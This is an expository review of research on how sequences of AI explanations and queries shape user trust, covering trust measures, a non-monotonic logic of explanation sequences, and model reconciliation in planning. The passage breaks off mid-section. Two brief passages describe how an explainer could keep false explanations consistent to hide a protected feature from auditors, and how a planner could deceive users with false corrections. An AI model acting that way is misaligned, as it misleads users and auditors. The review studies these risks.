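# How sequences of AI explanations and queries shape user trust across a session

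## What a session with an explained AI system is, and how trust in it is measured

Explainable AI is the branch of AI research concerned with giving people reasons for a system's outputs. Most of these reasons are local explanations, which each account for a single output, for example with a rule, a highlighted region of an image, or a short text. People usually submit several inputs, reading the output and explanation for each and revising what they expect of the system as they go. A session is one continuous period of such use by one person with one system, and each input is a query. Researchers study how far people come to depend on the system during a session and whether its performance justifies that dependence.

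### A session of five queries

Suppose a trainee at a credit union tries out an AI system that predicts whether borrowers will repay. She uses old applications, so she can look up the real outcome after each query. For each application, she makes her own guess, sees the system's prediction and a rule that explains it, and then decides on a final answer.

| Query | Applicant | Her first guess | System's output | Rule given as explanation | Her final answer | What happened |
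|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £30,000 income, no other loans | repays | repays | income above £25,000 → repays | repays | repaid |
| 2 | £20,000 income, no other loans | defaults | defaults | income of £25,000 or less → defaults | defaults | defaulted |
| 3 | £60,000 income, three other loans | repays | defaults | income above £50,000 and more than two other loans → defaults | repays | defaulted |
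| 4 | £60,000 income, one other loan | repays | repays | income above £25,000 → repays | repays | repaid |
| 5 | £40,000 income, three other loans | defaults | repays | income above £25,000 → repays | repays | defaulted |

At query 3, the rule from query 1 also covers the applicant and implies repayment, while the new rule implies default. The trainee takes this as a contradiction rather than reading the narrower rule as an exception to the broader one. She keeps her own guess, which is wrong. By query 5 she has correctly learned that several other loans are a bad sign. She has also seen the system get all four earlier queries right, including one where she disagreed with it. So she drops her correct guess and accepts the system's wrong output.

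A study of single explanations would miss nearly all of this. Someone who saw only query 1 or only query 3 would see a clear rule and a correct output. The two rules conflict with each other, so a rating of either rule alone could not reveal the conflict. Her mistake at query 5 also makes little sense without the four queries before it.

*On Interactive Explanations as Non-Monotonic Reasoning* (Paulino-Passos and Toni, 2022) starts from a pair of conflicting rules much like these. It separates the model, which produces the outputs, from the explainer, which produces the explanations and may draw on the history of inputs and outputs so far. It formally defines a set of explanations as consistent if they never imply two different outputs for the same input. The rules from queries 1 and 3 are inconsistent by this definition if read literally.

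### What the user believes, says and does

The trainee cannot see inside the model or the explainer, so she uses a mental model, which is her set of beliefs about how the system works and where it succeeds or fails. Her trust is her willingness to depend on the system, and her reliance is what she does with an output, such as accepting it, copying it or betting on it. *Measuring trust*, a comparison of trust questionnaires, links these in a sequence in which experience informs beliefs, beliefs influence attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour.

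Trust and reliance are only loosely linked, and researchers have often measured one while naming the other. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) compare two earlier experiments in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*. Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews and counted how often they followed the machine's prediction. Heatmaps and example-based explanations raised that count. Cheng and colleagues explained a university admissions algorithm to people and then surveyed their trust in it. The explanations improved comprehension but did not change trust scores. Both teams reported a result about "trust", but the first had measured reliance, so the two findings are compatible.

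Trust can rise without reliance rising too, because workload, self-confidence and the risk of the task also affect how much people rely on a system. Scharowski and colleagues cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which participants rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but relied on all of them equally. People may also rely on a system they distrust because they have no time to check its output.

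High trust and high reliance are good only when they match the system's actual performance, and the closeness of that match is called trust calibration. Accepting a wrong output is over-reliance, as at query 5, and rejecting a correct one is under-reliance, as at query 3. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) also describes calibration as a process in which the user corrects too much or too little trust over repeated use. A single measurement cannot show whether this process took place, because a user can have the right amount of trust without it, for instance by luck.

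### Questionnaires

Researchers usually measure trust in AI with questionnaires, which 89% of publications on the subject use, according to an estimate cited in *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024). Jian, Bisantz and Drury wrote the most popular questionnaire in 2000 for automation in general. People rate twelve statements, such as "The system is dependable" and "I am wary of the system", often from 1 to 7. Seven statements express trust and five express distrust. Many researchers reverse the ratings for the five distrust statements and average all twelve into one score.

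That single score is doubtful. Scharowski and colleagues had 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and fill in the questionnaire. A model with two factors, trust and distrust, fitted the answers acceptably, while a one-factor model fitted poorly. Someone can therefore feel a good deal of both at once, as the trainee might after query 3, but her average score would suggest only moderate trust.

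A further problem with measuring trust across a session is that people usually fill in a long questionnaire at the end. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026), which used two such questionnaires, acknowledges that both may be insensitive to moment-to-moment changes in trust. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) directly compared a questionnaire with case-by-case ratings. They showed 418 people 15 skin-lesion cases, each with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the pixels that influenced the model. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 100 for every case and completed a 30-item questionnaire before and after. The researchers had divided the cases into five sets with different mixes of right and wrong predictions. The set a person saw accounted for 6.4% of the variance in the case-by-case trust ratings but only 0.2%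 in the final questionnaire.

Short ratings after every case are therefore more sensitive, but crude. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of the field, notes that single questions are usually less reliable than sets of questions. Ventura and colleagues asked separately about trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The answers correlated at between .87 and .93, so people seem to have given much the same answer to all three questions. A change in one of these ratings is weak evidence that trust specifically has changed.

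### Agreement with the system

Behaviour is easier to sample, and *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a guide to the available measures, points out that behavioural measures can record every occasion on which a person relies on the machine, with little disruption to the task. Chatbot studies can also use interface logs. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), for example, compares the copying and pasting of users with high and low over-reliance. The weakness of behavioural measures is that reliance can be entirely passive, so a user who leaves an output alone may trust it or may not have read it.

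The simplest behavioural measure is the agreement fraction, the share of final answers that match the system's. It can make poor reliance look perfectly calibrated, as it does for the trainee. She agreed with the system on four of the five queries, and the system was right on four of the five. But on queries 1, 2 and 4 she had already reached the same answer by herself, so her agreement there does not measure reliance. On the two queries where she and the system differed, she chose the wrong answer both times. As a result, her final answers were 60% correct, while her first guesses and the system's outputs were each 80% correct.

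*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and describes two ratios that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023 to measure appropriate reliance. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the system's answer when they were first wrong and the system was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their own answer when they were first right and the system was wrong. To compute either ratio, researchers need people to answer once before seeing the system's answer and again afterwards, and 20 of the 22 experiments used this two-step procedure. Outside the laboratory, people often ask the system before thinking for themselves, so the procedure may make participants more independent than ordinary users.

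### Bets

Most definitions of trust require that a person has something to lose, and betting money meets that requirement. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) showed participants a question, a simulated system's answer and its stated confidence, with no explanation. Participants judged whether the answer was correct and bet between 0 and 10 cents on that judgement. The researchers preferred bets to self-reports because what people say tends to differ from what they do.

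In such a bet, the participant stakes money on her own verdict, which may be that the system is wrong, so a large bet can reflect firm distrust. A fall in the average bet means that people have become less sure they can tell good answers from bad ones. Being sure of this is close to trusting the stated confidence, but it isn't the same as being willing to depend on the system. Bets also vary with how willing a person is to take risks.

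Another design measures trust by how many points a participant entrusts to the AI. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) describes a trust game in which a participant receives 100 points and sends any part of them to an AI. The experimenters triple the amount sent, and the AI decides how much to return. Participants knew that the AI aimed to maximise its own points, so the amount they sent reflects hope of fair treatment more than any view about accuracy, which makes it the wrong measure for a loan predictor.

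### Reported beliefs about accuracy

Another approach is to ask users for a prediction that can be checked. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, asked 240 people after each trial how likely the AI was to answer correctly on the next one, from 0 to 100. Participants saw the AI's answers without explanations and learned the correct answer after each trial. Unlike a questionnaire score, their estimates are on the same scale as the AI's performance. A person who says 75 when the system is right 60% of the time is 15 points too optimistic, but nobody knows what accuracy a trust score of 5 out of 7 should correspond to.

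After query 5, the trainee could report exactly the right number, 80, and still not know which applicants the system gets wrong. The reported belief doesn't determine what a person will do, either. Biswas and colleagues also recorded whether participants handed each task to the AI or did it themselves. When belief in the AI was equal, participants with more confidence in their own ability handed over fewer tasks.

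### Predicting the system's next output

To test the content of a user's mental model, which the measures so far don't cover, researchers ask people to predict what the system will do on a new input. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed participants a yes/no question, a language model's answer to it, and a follow-up question, then asked them to predict the model's answer to the follow-up rather than give their own. Participants made this prediction first without the model's explanation of its original answer and then with it. The explanations made their predictions more accurate.

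To make the test fair, *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) separates the explained items from the test items, since an explanation can otherwise give the answer away, and compares the results with those of people who saw the same examples without explanations. Hong and Roth also used language models as judges in place of people, and the benefit of explanations depended strongly on how they had altered the original question to create the follow-up. A stronger judge gained less than a weaker one because it could already predict many answers without help.

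People also fill gaps in an explanation with what they know about the world. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) treats this as a source of noise, so it asks people to judge whether the explanation logically implies an answer to the new question. If someone had asked the trainee at query 5 what the system would output, she would probably have said "defaults", since she had just learned that several loans are a bad sign. The applicant did default, but the system did not predict it, because its exception applied only above £50,000. Even perfect prediction would not amount to trust, because a person who knows exactly when a system fails may have good reason to avoid it.

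*Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) recommends using several measures together, but few researchers do. Of the 65 papers that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed, about 40% measured what people reported, 26% measured behaviour, and 20% combined the two.

### Order, and three kinds of change

If the trainee had met the same five applicants in reverse order, the system would have made its one mistake first and then been right four times. If she ended up trusting it less than she did after the original order, the difference would be an order effect, since the cases and the accuracy are the same. Primacy means that early items get too much weight, so the early mistake would keep her trust low. Recency means that late items get too much weight, so the reversed session should leave her more trusting than the original did, because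 the mistake came first.

Both concern change within a session. Change between sessions is a separate matter because a week's break may weaken an impression or make it firmer. Dhuliawala and colleagues, whose experiment lasted 6.7 minutes on average, suggest that longer gaps between uses might dampen strong feelings of trust or mistrust, but they did not test this. A person may also carry expectations from one task to another, even within a single session, as when a system corrects her grammar and then plans her holiday. Biswas and colleagues found that a belief 10 points higher at the end of one task was associated with a belief 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next.

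### Why research began with single explanations

Paulino-Passos and Toni observe that much of the literature treats explanation as "a one-off task". One reason is that a local explanation is about a single output, so the obvious way to evaluate it is to show it to someone and ask what they think. Another is experimental control. When users choose their own queries, no two of them see the same history, and their ratings become hard to compare. Ventura and colleagues used fixed images instead of an interactive tool so that they could compare each person's ratings with the known accuracy of the cases that person had seen. As a result, no participant in their study queried the system.

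Of the studies in Mehrotra and colleagues' review, 63% measured trust more than once, and a third measured it only once. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reports that the field still lacks a consensus on how to measure reliance as it develops over repeated use.

The evidence on sessions comes from logical models of explanation sequences, mathematical models of changing trust, controlled experiments, and a smaller number of observations of longer use. The experiments rely heavily on lay participants, who made up the sample in 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. They also differ in what participants saw, which limits how far one can combine their results. Biswas and colleagues' participants learned the right answer every time but never saw an explanation. Ventura and colleagues showed participants explanatory cues with every output, but only the researchers knew which outputs were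 right.

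## A logic for sequences of queries and explanations

The trainee thought two rules about loans contradicted each other. Whether they do so depends on how one combines them. Logicians had studied that problem long before anyone applied it to explanations.

In classical logic, adding more premises never invalidates a conclusion. Logicians call this property monotonicity, and everyday reasoning often lacks it. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor (1990), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, give the example of a bird called Tweety. Someone who believes that most birds fly and that penguins don't will infer that Tweety flies. On learning that Tweety is a penguin, she will drop that conclusion, though she still believes that most birds fly and that Tweety is a bird. Such reasoning is non-monotonic. Paulino-Passos and Toni propose that people reason this way from explanations.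 Each explanation is a premise and each expectation about the system's outputs is a conclusion, so a later explanation can lead someone to drop an earlier expectation.

### The classifier, the explainer and the history

The model has a set of possible inputs and a set of possible outputs. The classifier is a function from inputs to outputs, so the same input always gets the same output. The model treats both the classifier and the explainer as black boxes.

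The explainer is also a function. It takes the sequence of input-output pairs so far and returns a sequence of explanations, one for each pair. Paulino-Passos and Toni give it the whole history because an honest designer could use earlier queries to improve later explanations, and a dishonest one could use them to keep false explanations consistent. They cite an argument by Le Merrer and Trédan that a local explanation can always hide how the system used a protected feature, and that an auditor can detect this by querying repeatedly and looking for contradictions. An explainer with access to the history could avoid those contradictions, so their absence is weak evidence of honesty.

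The explainer returns the full sequence after every query, so its explanation of query 1 could change after query 5. An explainer is interaction-stable if its explanation of each past pair stays the same however the session continues. Any explainer that handles each pair without using the history is interaction-stable. An explainer without this property could correct a misleading explanation, but the user would already have read the old version and would need to be told about the change.

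### From explanations to expected outputs

The model's central relation, written (E₀, …, Eₙ) ⊨ (x, y), means that the explanations so far, taken together, commit the system to output y for input x. Paulino-Passos and Toni leave the details of the relation open because these depend on the kind of explanation, but they intend it to capture how a user would interpret the explanation. For the rule "income above £25,000 → repays", the obvious choice is a commitment to "repays" for every applicant above that income, including those the trainee has not tried.

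They derive two more relations from this one:

- **Between input-output pairs.** A history entails a pair (x, y), written with the symbol ⊢, if the explanations that the explainer returns for that history commit the system to y for x. This is what a user who has seen those outputs and explanations should expect for x.
- **Between explanations.** A sequence of explanations entails a further explanation E, written ⊢ₑ, if the sequence already has every commitment that E has by itself.

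The derived relations are necessary because the standard properties of non-monotonic logic require premises and conclusions of the same kind. The relation ⊨ goes from explanations to input-output pairs, so the property that a premise follows from itself cannot be stated for it.

### Two rules that clash

Suppose each input is a pair of numbers (f, g) and the output is 0 or 1. The user queries (5, 0). The output is 1, and the explanation is the rule "f above 0 → 1". She then queries (20, 5) and expects 1 again, since 20 is above 0. But the output is 0, and the explanation is the rule "f above 10 and g above 3 → 0".

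The simplest way to combine the rules is to apply every rule that covers an input. The rules then require the system to output both 1 and 0 for (20, 5) and for every other input with f above 10 and g above 3, so the two explanations are inconsistent.

The user could also treat the narrower rule as an exception. One rule is more specific than another if every input that meets its conditions also meets the other's. Any input with f above 10 and g above 3 also has f above 0, so the rule with two conditions is more specific. If only the most specific applicable rule counts, the expected output is 0 for (20, 5) and still 1 for (5, 0), and the contradiction disappears. The relation is now non-monotonic because adding the narrow rule removes a conclusion that followed from the broad rule alone, that the output for (20, 5) is 1.

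With this reading, the trainee would have avoided her mistake at query 3, where the narrower rule correctly implied default. It would not have helped her at query 5, where only the broad rule applied and the system was wrong, because explanations can be consistent and describe a classifier perfectly even when the classifier is bad.

Counterfactual explanations, which describe a changed input that would have received a different output, can clash much as rules can. *On Monotonicity of Dispute Trees as Explanations for Case-Based Reasoning* (Paulino-Passos and Toni, 2022) gives an example. A credit applicant aged 50 with an income of £50,000 gets output 1, and the explanation is that someone aged 75 with £43,000 would have got 0. If the user takes this to be the smallest change that matters, anyone in between should still get 1, including an applicant aged 65 with £45,000. But that applicant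 gets 0, and the new explanation is that someone aged 59 with £43,000 would have got 1. The new explanation covers a smaller range of ages and incomes within the range of the old one, so preferring the more specific explanation again removes the contradiction.

### Properties that a user might rely on

The table defines five properties. The letters s and t each stand for an input-output pair, and the last three definitions use the relation between pairs.

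| Property | Definition | What it means for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The explanations never commit the system to two outputs for one input | She never has to choose between two expectations |
| Non-monotonicity | In at least one case, adding an explanation removes a commitment | An expectation can lapse during the session |
| Reflexivity | A history entails every pair in it | The explanations still account for every output she has seen |
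| Cautious monotonicity | If a history entails both s and t, the history with s added still entails t | When the system does what she expected, her other expectations survive |
| Cut | If a history entails s, and the history with s added entails t, the history alone already entailed t | When the system does what she expected, she gains no new expectations |

According to Kraus and colleagues, the logician Dov Gabbay proposed reflexivity, cautious monotonicity and cut as the minimum conditions for a relation to count as a non-monotonic logic. Paulino-Passos and Toni restate these conditions for sequences, where logicians normally use sets.

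A failure of reflexivity between pairs would be a serious fault, because the user would have seen an output that the explanations no longer account for. A failure between explanations is often harmless. In the example above, the broad rule alone implies 1 for (20, 5), but the two rules together do not. The sequence therefore fails to entail one of its own members, but only because the broad rule has acquired an exception.

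### A confirmed expectation that overturns another

Under cautious monotonicity, only a surprise should make a user give up an expectation. A variant of the example violates this property. The session starts as before, with output 1 for (5, 0) and the rule "f above 0 → 1", so the user expects 1 for both (20, 5) and (20, −10).

She queries (20, 5) and gets 1, as expected. This time the explanation contains two rules:

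- f above 10 and g above 0 → 1
- f above 10 and g at most 0 → 0

Both are more specific than the original rule, so they take precedence over it. For (20, −10), the expected output is now 0. The user's expectation has reversed even though the only new output she saw was the one she had predicted.

The violation comes from the rule for g at most 0, which does not apply to the input she asked about. If the explainer had returned only the rule that covers (20, 5), neither of her expectations would have been violated. But if the classifier does output 0 when f is above 10 and g is at most 0, she would then have kept a false expectation until she queried such an input. In that case the violation lets her discover the error sooner, so she seems to have little reason to object to it.

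The same example also violates cut, because the user gains an expectation of 0 for (20, −10). Under a consistent relation, any reversal violates both properties, since the user loses one expectation and gains its opposite. A milder change can violate only one. If the explanation for (20, 5) had been "g above 3 → 1", the user would have lost no expectations, but she would now expect 1 for inputs such as (−5, 10), which the original rule did not cover. This change violates only cut, and most people would call it learning.

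Paulino-Passos and Toni also hypothesize that violations of cut matter less, since a further explanation may only add detail. Their other hypothesis is that cautious monotonicity could make a session more comfortable because the user would revise her beliefs less often.

### Combining explanations sceptically

Preferring the more specific rule settles a conflict only when one rule's range lies inside the other's. The rules "f above 10 → 0" and "g above 3 → 1" overlap at (20, 5), but neither is an exception to the other. Paulino-Passos and Toni define a sceptical way to combine explanations that also handles this case. It builds up the user's expectations one explanation at a time:

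1. If the earlier explanations already covered every input that the new explanation covers, the new one counts as more specific and overrides them.
2. Otherwise, wherever the new explanation and the earlier ones imply different outputs, the user should expect nothing in particular.
3. In that second case, all commitments that do not conflict remain in force.

With the two overlapping rules, the user expects 0 for (20, 0) and 1 for (0, 5), and has no expectation for (20, 5).

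This definition makes the order of the queries matter. Suppose the user sees the two clashing rules from the first example in reverse order, first (20, 5) with output 0 and the narrow rule, then (5, 0) with output 1 and the broad rule. The broad rule covers inputs that the narrow one did not, so it does not count as more specific, and the two commitments for (20, 5) cancel out. The user then has no expectation for (20, 5), even though she has already seen its output, which also violates reflexivity. In the original order, she would correctly expect 0.

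A third query can produce an effect like recency. Suppose that after the original two queries, (7, 0) gets output 1 with the rule "f above 5 → 1". The earlier rules already covered every input with f above 5, so the new rule overrides them all. The expected output for (20, 5) then goes back to 1, even though the user saw the system output 0 for that input. Comparing the rules one by one, as in the first example, avoids both problems, because "f above 10 and g above 3" is the narrowest rule whatever order the rules arrive in.

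### Explanations that stop being valid

In this model, the explanations can stay fixed while their consequences change. The earlier *Non-Monotonic Explanation Functions* (Amgoud, 2021) treats the explanations themselves as non-monotonic. It distinguishes absolute explanations, which hold across all possible inputs, from plausible ones, which an explainer constructs from only some of those inputs. Two popular explainers, LIME and Anchors, produce plausible explanations.

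Amgoud (2021), in the talk *Explaining Black-Box Classifiers*, illustrates the difference with a classifier that predicts whether someone will go hiking. The explainer has seen seven people. The classifier predicted no hike for everyone who was not on vacation and a hike for everyone who had no meeting, so the rules "no vacation → no hike" and "no meeting → hike" both fit. The rules conflict for a person with neither a vacation nor a meeting, but none of the seven was in that position. Amgoud calls explanations incoherent when compatible conditions lead to different outputs. Incoherence is the same fault as inconsistency when one pools the rules.

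New cases can also invalidate an explanation. For one of the people predicted to stay at home, the explanation "a concert and no exhibition → no hike" fits the data. It no longer holds once an eighth person is added who has a concert, no exhibition and a predicted hike. An explainer that recomputed its explanations in this way after each query would not be interaction-stable.

Amgoud restores coherence by treating explanations as arguments. Two arguments attack each other if their conditions are compatible but their outputs differ. The explainer finds every set of arguments that contains no attacks and can't be extended without creating one, then keeps only the arguments that appear in all of these sets. The result is always coherent, but it can be empty. In the hiking example, no argument appears in all four sets, so nobody gets an explanation. The explainer could instead pick one set, such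 as the one that explains every prediction by vacations, but the choice would be arbitrary because another set explains them equally well by meetings.

Unlike Amgoud, Paulino-Passos and Toni use sequences, which preserve the order of a session, and state separately what follows from the explanations. Their theory determines what a user should expect after reading the explanations, whereas Amgoud's determines which explanations remain after a new case.

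### Evidence from the psychology of reasoning

The proposal assumes that people reason non-monotonically from if-then statements. The best-known evidence is an experiment by Byrne (1989, *Suppressing valid inferences with conditionals*). Participants read that if a woman has an essay to write, she will study late in the library, and that she has an essay to write. Nearly all concluded that she will study late. When Byrne added the sentence "If the library stays open, she will study late in the library", only 38% still accepted the conclusion. Psychologists call this the suppression effect. Ragni, Eichhorn and Kern-Isberner (2016, *Simulating Human Inferences in the Light of New Information*) note that others have often replicated it.

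*Conditionals, Context, and the Suppression Effect* (Cariani and Rips, 2015) reports that in a further experiment by Byrne, every participant accepted the conclusion once the premises stated that the extra condition was met. People had therefore come to see the original rule as depending on a condition that might not hold, rather than rejecting the rule.

Cariani and Rips also tested something closer to a broad rule with a narrow exception. They asked 31 students whether conclusions followed logically from short sets of premises. Given "If it was raining, Alicia got wet" and "It was raining", the students accepted "Alicia got wet" 99% of the time. Acceptance fell to 35% when the premises also included "If Alicia remembered her umbrella, Alicia did not get wet", and to 20% when the added premise was instead an explicit exception to the original rule, "If it was raining and Alicia remembered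 her umbrella, Alicia did not get wet".

This is good evidence that people let a narrower rule limit a broader one, but weaker evidence that they do so in the way the model describes. The students did not know whether Alicia had remembered her umbrella, whereas a user who queries (20, 5) knows both numbers. Under the specificity reading, an exception matters only when its conditions are met, so one keeps believing that Tweety flies until one learns that Tweety is a penguin. Most students gave up the conclusion merely because an exception was possible, although the instructions encouraged caution by asking whether the conclusion must be true.

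For explanations, this suggests that a narrow rule could make users doubt the broad rule even where the exception does not apply. *The suppression of Modus Ponens as a case of pragmatic preconditional reasoning* supports that possibility. It attributes suppression to a loss of confidence that arises because mentioning a requirement hints that it might not be met. Cariani and Rips also explain the effect by how people interpret what others tell them. On their account, each new conditional brings to mind possibilities that the listener had been ignoring, and no special non-monotonic logic is needed. If they are right, the effect in a session could depend on whether users interpret an explanation as they would a remark from another person.

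The evidence for cautious monotonicity is more mixed. In *Rationality in human nonmonotonic inference*, Da Silva Neves, Bonnefon and Raufaste asked 88 psychology students how possible various descriptions of strangers were. One test started from two beliefs, that lawyers normally don't dye their hair red and that lawyers normally have large incomes. Cautious monotonicity predicts that people who hold both beliefs will also believe that lawyers with large incomes normally don't dye their hair red. Students who accepted the premises were more likely to accept the conclusion, but the association was only about 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For cut, it was between 0.32 and 0.45, depending on how the researchers scored the answers. The same team's *An empirical test for patterns of nonmonotonic inference* again supported cautious monotonicity, but cut failed with one of the two kinds of content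 they tried.

*Cognitive Defeasible Reasoning* (Baker, Denny and colleagues, 2020) reports answers from 29 online workers. Of these, 72% accepted an inference by cautious monotonicity in an everyday story, but fewer than half accepted the same inference when letters replaced the story. Most also accepted chains of the form "if A then B, if B then C, so if A then C" (72% in a story and 66% with letters), which non-monotonic logics reject because an exception can break them. Two other studies are more favourable to these logics. *Nonmonotonicity and Human Probabilistic Reasoning* (Pfeifer and Kleiter, 2007) concludes from four experiments with probabilities that people reason non-monotonically. *An overview of possibilistic handling of default reasoning, with experimental studies* (Benferhat, Bonnefon and da Silva Neves, 2005) reports further support for the standard properties from a test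 of 13 patterns of inference.

People clearly withdraw conclusions when they learn more. Whether they obey cautious monotonicity or cut seems to depend on the content and wording. All these participants judged statements about topics such as lawyers and libraries, and none saw an AI system's output or explanation.

### Whether an explanation commits a system to anything

Paulino-Passos and Toni define commitment in terms of how the user interprets an explanation, so a commitment doesn't guarantee that the classifier will produce the output the user expects. A commitment is reliable only if the explanation is also faithful, meaning that whenever it implies an output for an input, the classifier produces that output.

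An absolute explanation, in Amgoud's sense, is faithful by construction because it lists features that guarantee the output for every input that has them. Two absolute explanations of different outputs can never cover the same input, so they never contradict each other and the user never has to retract a conclusion. But finding them requires examining the whole input space, which Amgoud considers infeasible in practice.

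In their paper on dispute trees, Paulino-Passos and Toni give a practical case, a classifier that decides loan applications by arguing from past ones. It starts from a default, which is to refuse an applicant aged 30 with an income of £25,000. A past case counts only if it lies between the default and the new applicant in both age and income. The explanation is a tree of the past cases that settled the decision. For an applicant aged 90 with £200,000, the tree runs as follows:

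- A past approval at age 40 and £30,000 defeats the default refusal.
- A past refusal at age 60 and £42,000 challenges that approval.
- A past approval at age 86 and £150,000 defeats the challenge.

The same tree also covers an applicant aged 50 with £50,000. The refusal at age 60 does not apply because this applicant is younger, so the approval at age 40 still holds. Paulino-Passos and Toni prove that whenever a tree can be reused like this, it gives the same output as the classifier. These explanations are therefore faithful, and they are also interaction-stable, consistent and monotonic.

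They achieve this by implying less about what the system will decide. For an applicant aged 19 with £110,000, the tree implies nothing, although the classifier approves the loan based on a past case that the tree does not contain. An explainer could even respond to every query by repeating the input and the output. Its explanations would be faithful and consistent, and would satisfy reflexivity, cautious monotonicity and cut, but they would be useless because they would give the user no information about inputs she has not tried. The formal properties are worth having only in explanations that also provide this information.

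Users seem to apply explanations to new inputs, as Hong and Roth's participants did. How they do so is much less clear when the explanation is not a rule. A highlighted region of an image implies no definite output for the next image, and two viewers may draw different conclusions from it. Someone who wants to check such explanations for consistency must first decide how to interpret them, and the result will depend on that decision. Paulino-Passos and Toni mention that one could merge the local explanations into a single description of the whole model and take the commitments from that.

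### Limits and later work

The model covers only deterministic explainers. Many explainers use random sampling and can explain the same history differently each time. Paulino-Passos and Toni note that to cover these, the history would have to include past explanations as well as inputs and outputs, and they leave this extension to future work. The classifier must also stay fixed, so the model excludes systems that learn from the user's corrections. A chatbot fits only if the entire conversation so far counts as the input, since its answer can depend on earlier messages.

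The user in the model is equally idealised. She remembers every explanation and works out all its consequences, which is plausible for two short rules but not for fifty. The formalism does not represent trust. Its definitions determine when an expectation has failed, but not whether the user noticed or how much confidence she lost. Paulino-Passos and Toni suggest that inconsistent explanations may reduce confidence in the system, but they did not test this or the effect of any other property on users. Their paper on dispute trees also leaves user studies to future work.

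A later thesis, *Non-monotonicity in case-based reasoning and explanations with applications to legal reasoning* (Paulino Passos, 2023), proves that the general method behind the loan classifier violates cautious monotonicity, meaning that adding a case to its records with exactly the outcome it had predicted can change its predictions for other cases. The thesis presents a variant that satisfies both cautious monotonicity and cut, and compares it with the original on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending. These results concern how the classifier reasons from past cases, and do not show how users respond to its explanations.

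## Formal models in which the user and the system correct each other

In Paulino-Passos and Toni's model, the user reads explanations and changes her expectations, but she cannot reply, and nothing she thinks affects the classifier. Other formal models allow an exchange in which the system corrects the user's mental model, the user corrects the system, or both.

### Correcting the user's model of a plan

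An automated planner searches for the sequence of actions that reaches a goal at the lowest total cost. Its model contains the starting state, the goal, and each action's cost, preconditions and effects. The lowest-cost plan in this model can look wasteful or impossible to a user with different beliefs about the actions. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017) introduced the idea that an explanation should resolve this difference. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021) set out the full theory in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*.

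The theory starts from the system's model, the system's estimate of the user's model, and a plan that is optimal in the system's model. Each step changes one item in the user's model to match the system's, until the plan is optimal in the user's model too. The explanation is the set of these corrections.

In their example, a mobile robot called Fetch must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. To deliver a block, the robot picks it up, tucks, moves, and puts it down. The user doesn't know of any conditions for moving, so the tuck looks unnecessary. Telling the user that moving requires a tucked arm is the only correction needed to justify it.

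A later correction can undo that explanation. If the user learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, but still does not know that tucking lowers it, she will expect the robot to tuck and then crouch, and the plan will look wrong again. Sreedharan and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further correction towards the system's model can undo it. Like cautious monotonicity, this protects an earlier conclusion, but it does so even when the new information is surprising. The shortest monotonic explanation here has two corrections, that tucking lowers the torso and that moving requires a lowered torso. The user still doesn't know that the arm must be tucked, but she can now see the tuck as a way to lower the torso. Listing every difference between the models would take three corrections.

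Finding short explanations takes a lot of computation because the program has to plan again for each set of corrections it considers. On four block-stacking problems, the search took 2 to 18 seconds when the models differed in three places, and 48 seconds to almost two hours when they differed in ten. *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* proves that a yes-or-no version of the problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class most computer scientists believe is harder than NP.

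The system also has to know what the user believes. If it is unsure, it can look for corrections that work for every model she might have, but then it may tell her things she already knows. It can also ask her for feedback. In a search-and-rescue example, the robot asks its commander whether she knows that a path has collapsed. She does, so the plan already makes sense to her and needs no explanation.

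Only the system makes corrections, even when the user is right about the world and the system is wrong. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that the system can explain only what it believes, and that it could use the same method to deceive the user if it were allowed to give corrections it knows are false.

One study tested the theory with 22 students, who marked corrections on a teammate's outdated map of a damaged building to show that a route was the best available. The 12 students who had no limit mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other 10, who were told to use as little information as possible, mostly produced the shortest explanation that justified the route. People can therefore explain as the theory describes, but they don't aim for brevity unless asked.

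In the other study, 27 people each judged 12 routes. They saw each route on a map that might be out of date, and could spend five points to see corrections. They earned 50 points for judging correctly whether the route was the best or merely workable, and lost 20 for a wrong judgement. Those who asked for corrections usually judged correctly. But people did not ask about 40% of the time when the route was suboptimal on their own map, and they did ask about a third of the time when it was already optimal. The theory assumes that users can work out the best plan from what they believe, and these results suggest that many could not.

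Most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown, but the study measured this with one question at the end and had no comparison group. Sreedharan and colleagues also checked whether people asked for fewer explanations as the session went on, which could have been a sign of growing trust, but found no clear trend.

### Letting the user object

*Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) drops two assumptions made in most work on model reconciliation: that the system knows the user's model in advance, and that one explanation is enough. In its dialogues, the user asks about a claim and the system gives an argument for it. Either side can respond with a counterargument. The dialogue stops when the user has no new question or objection and says she understands. It must stop eventually because each side has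 finitely many arguments and cannot repeat one.

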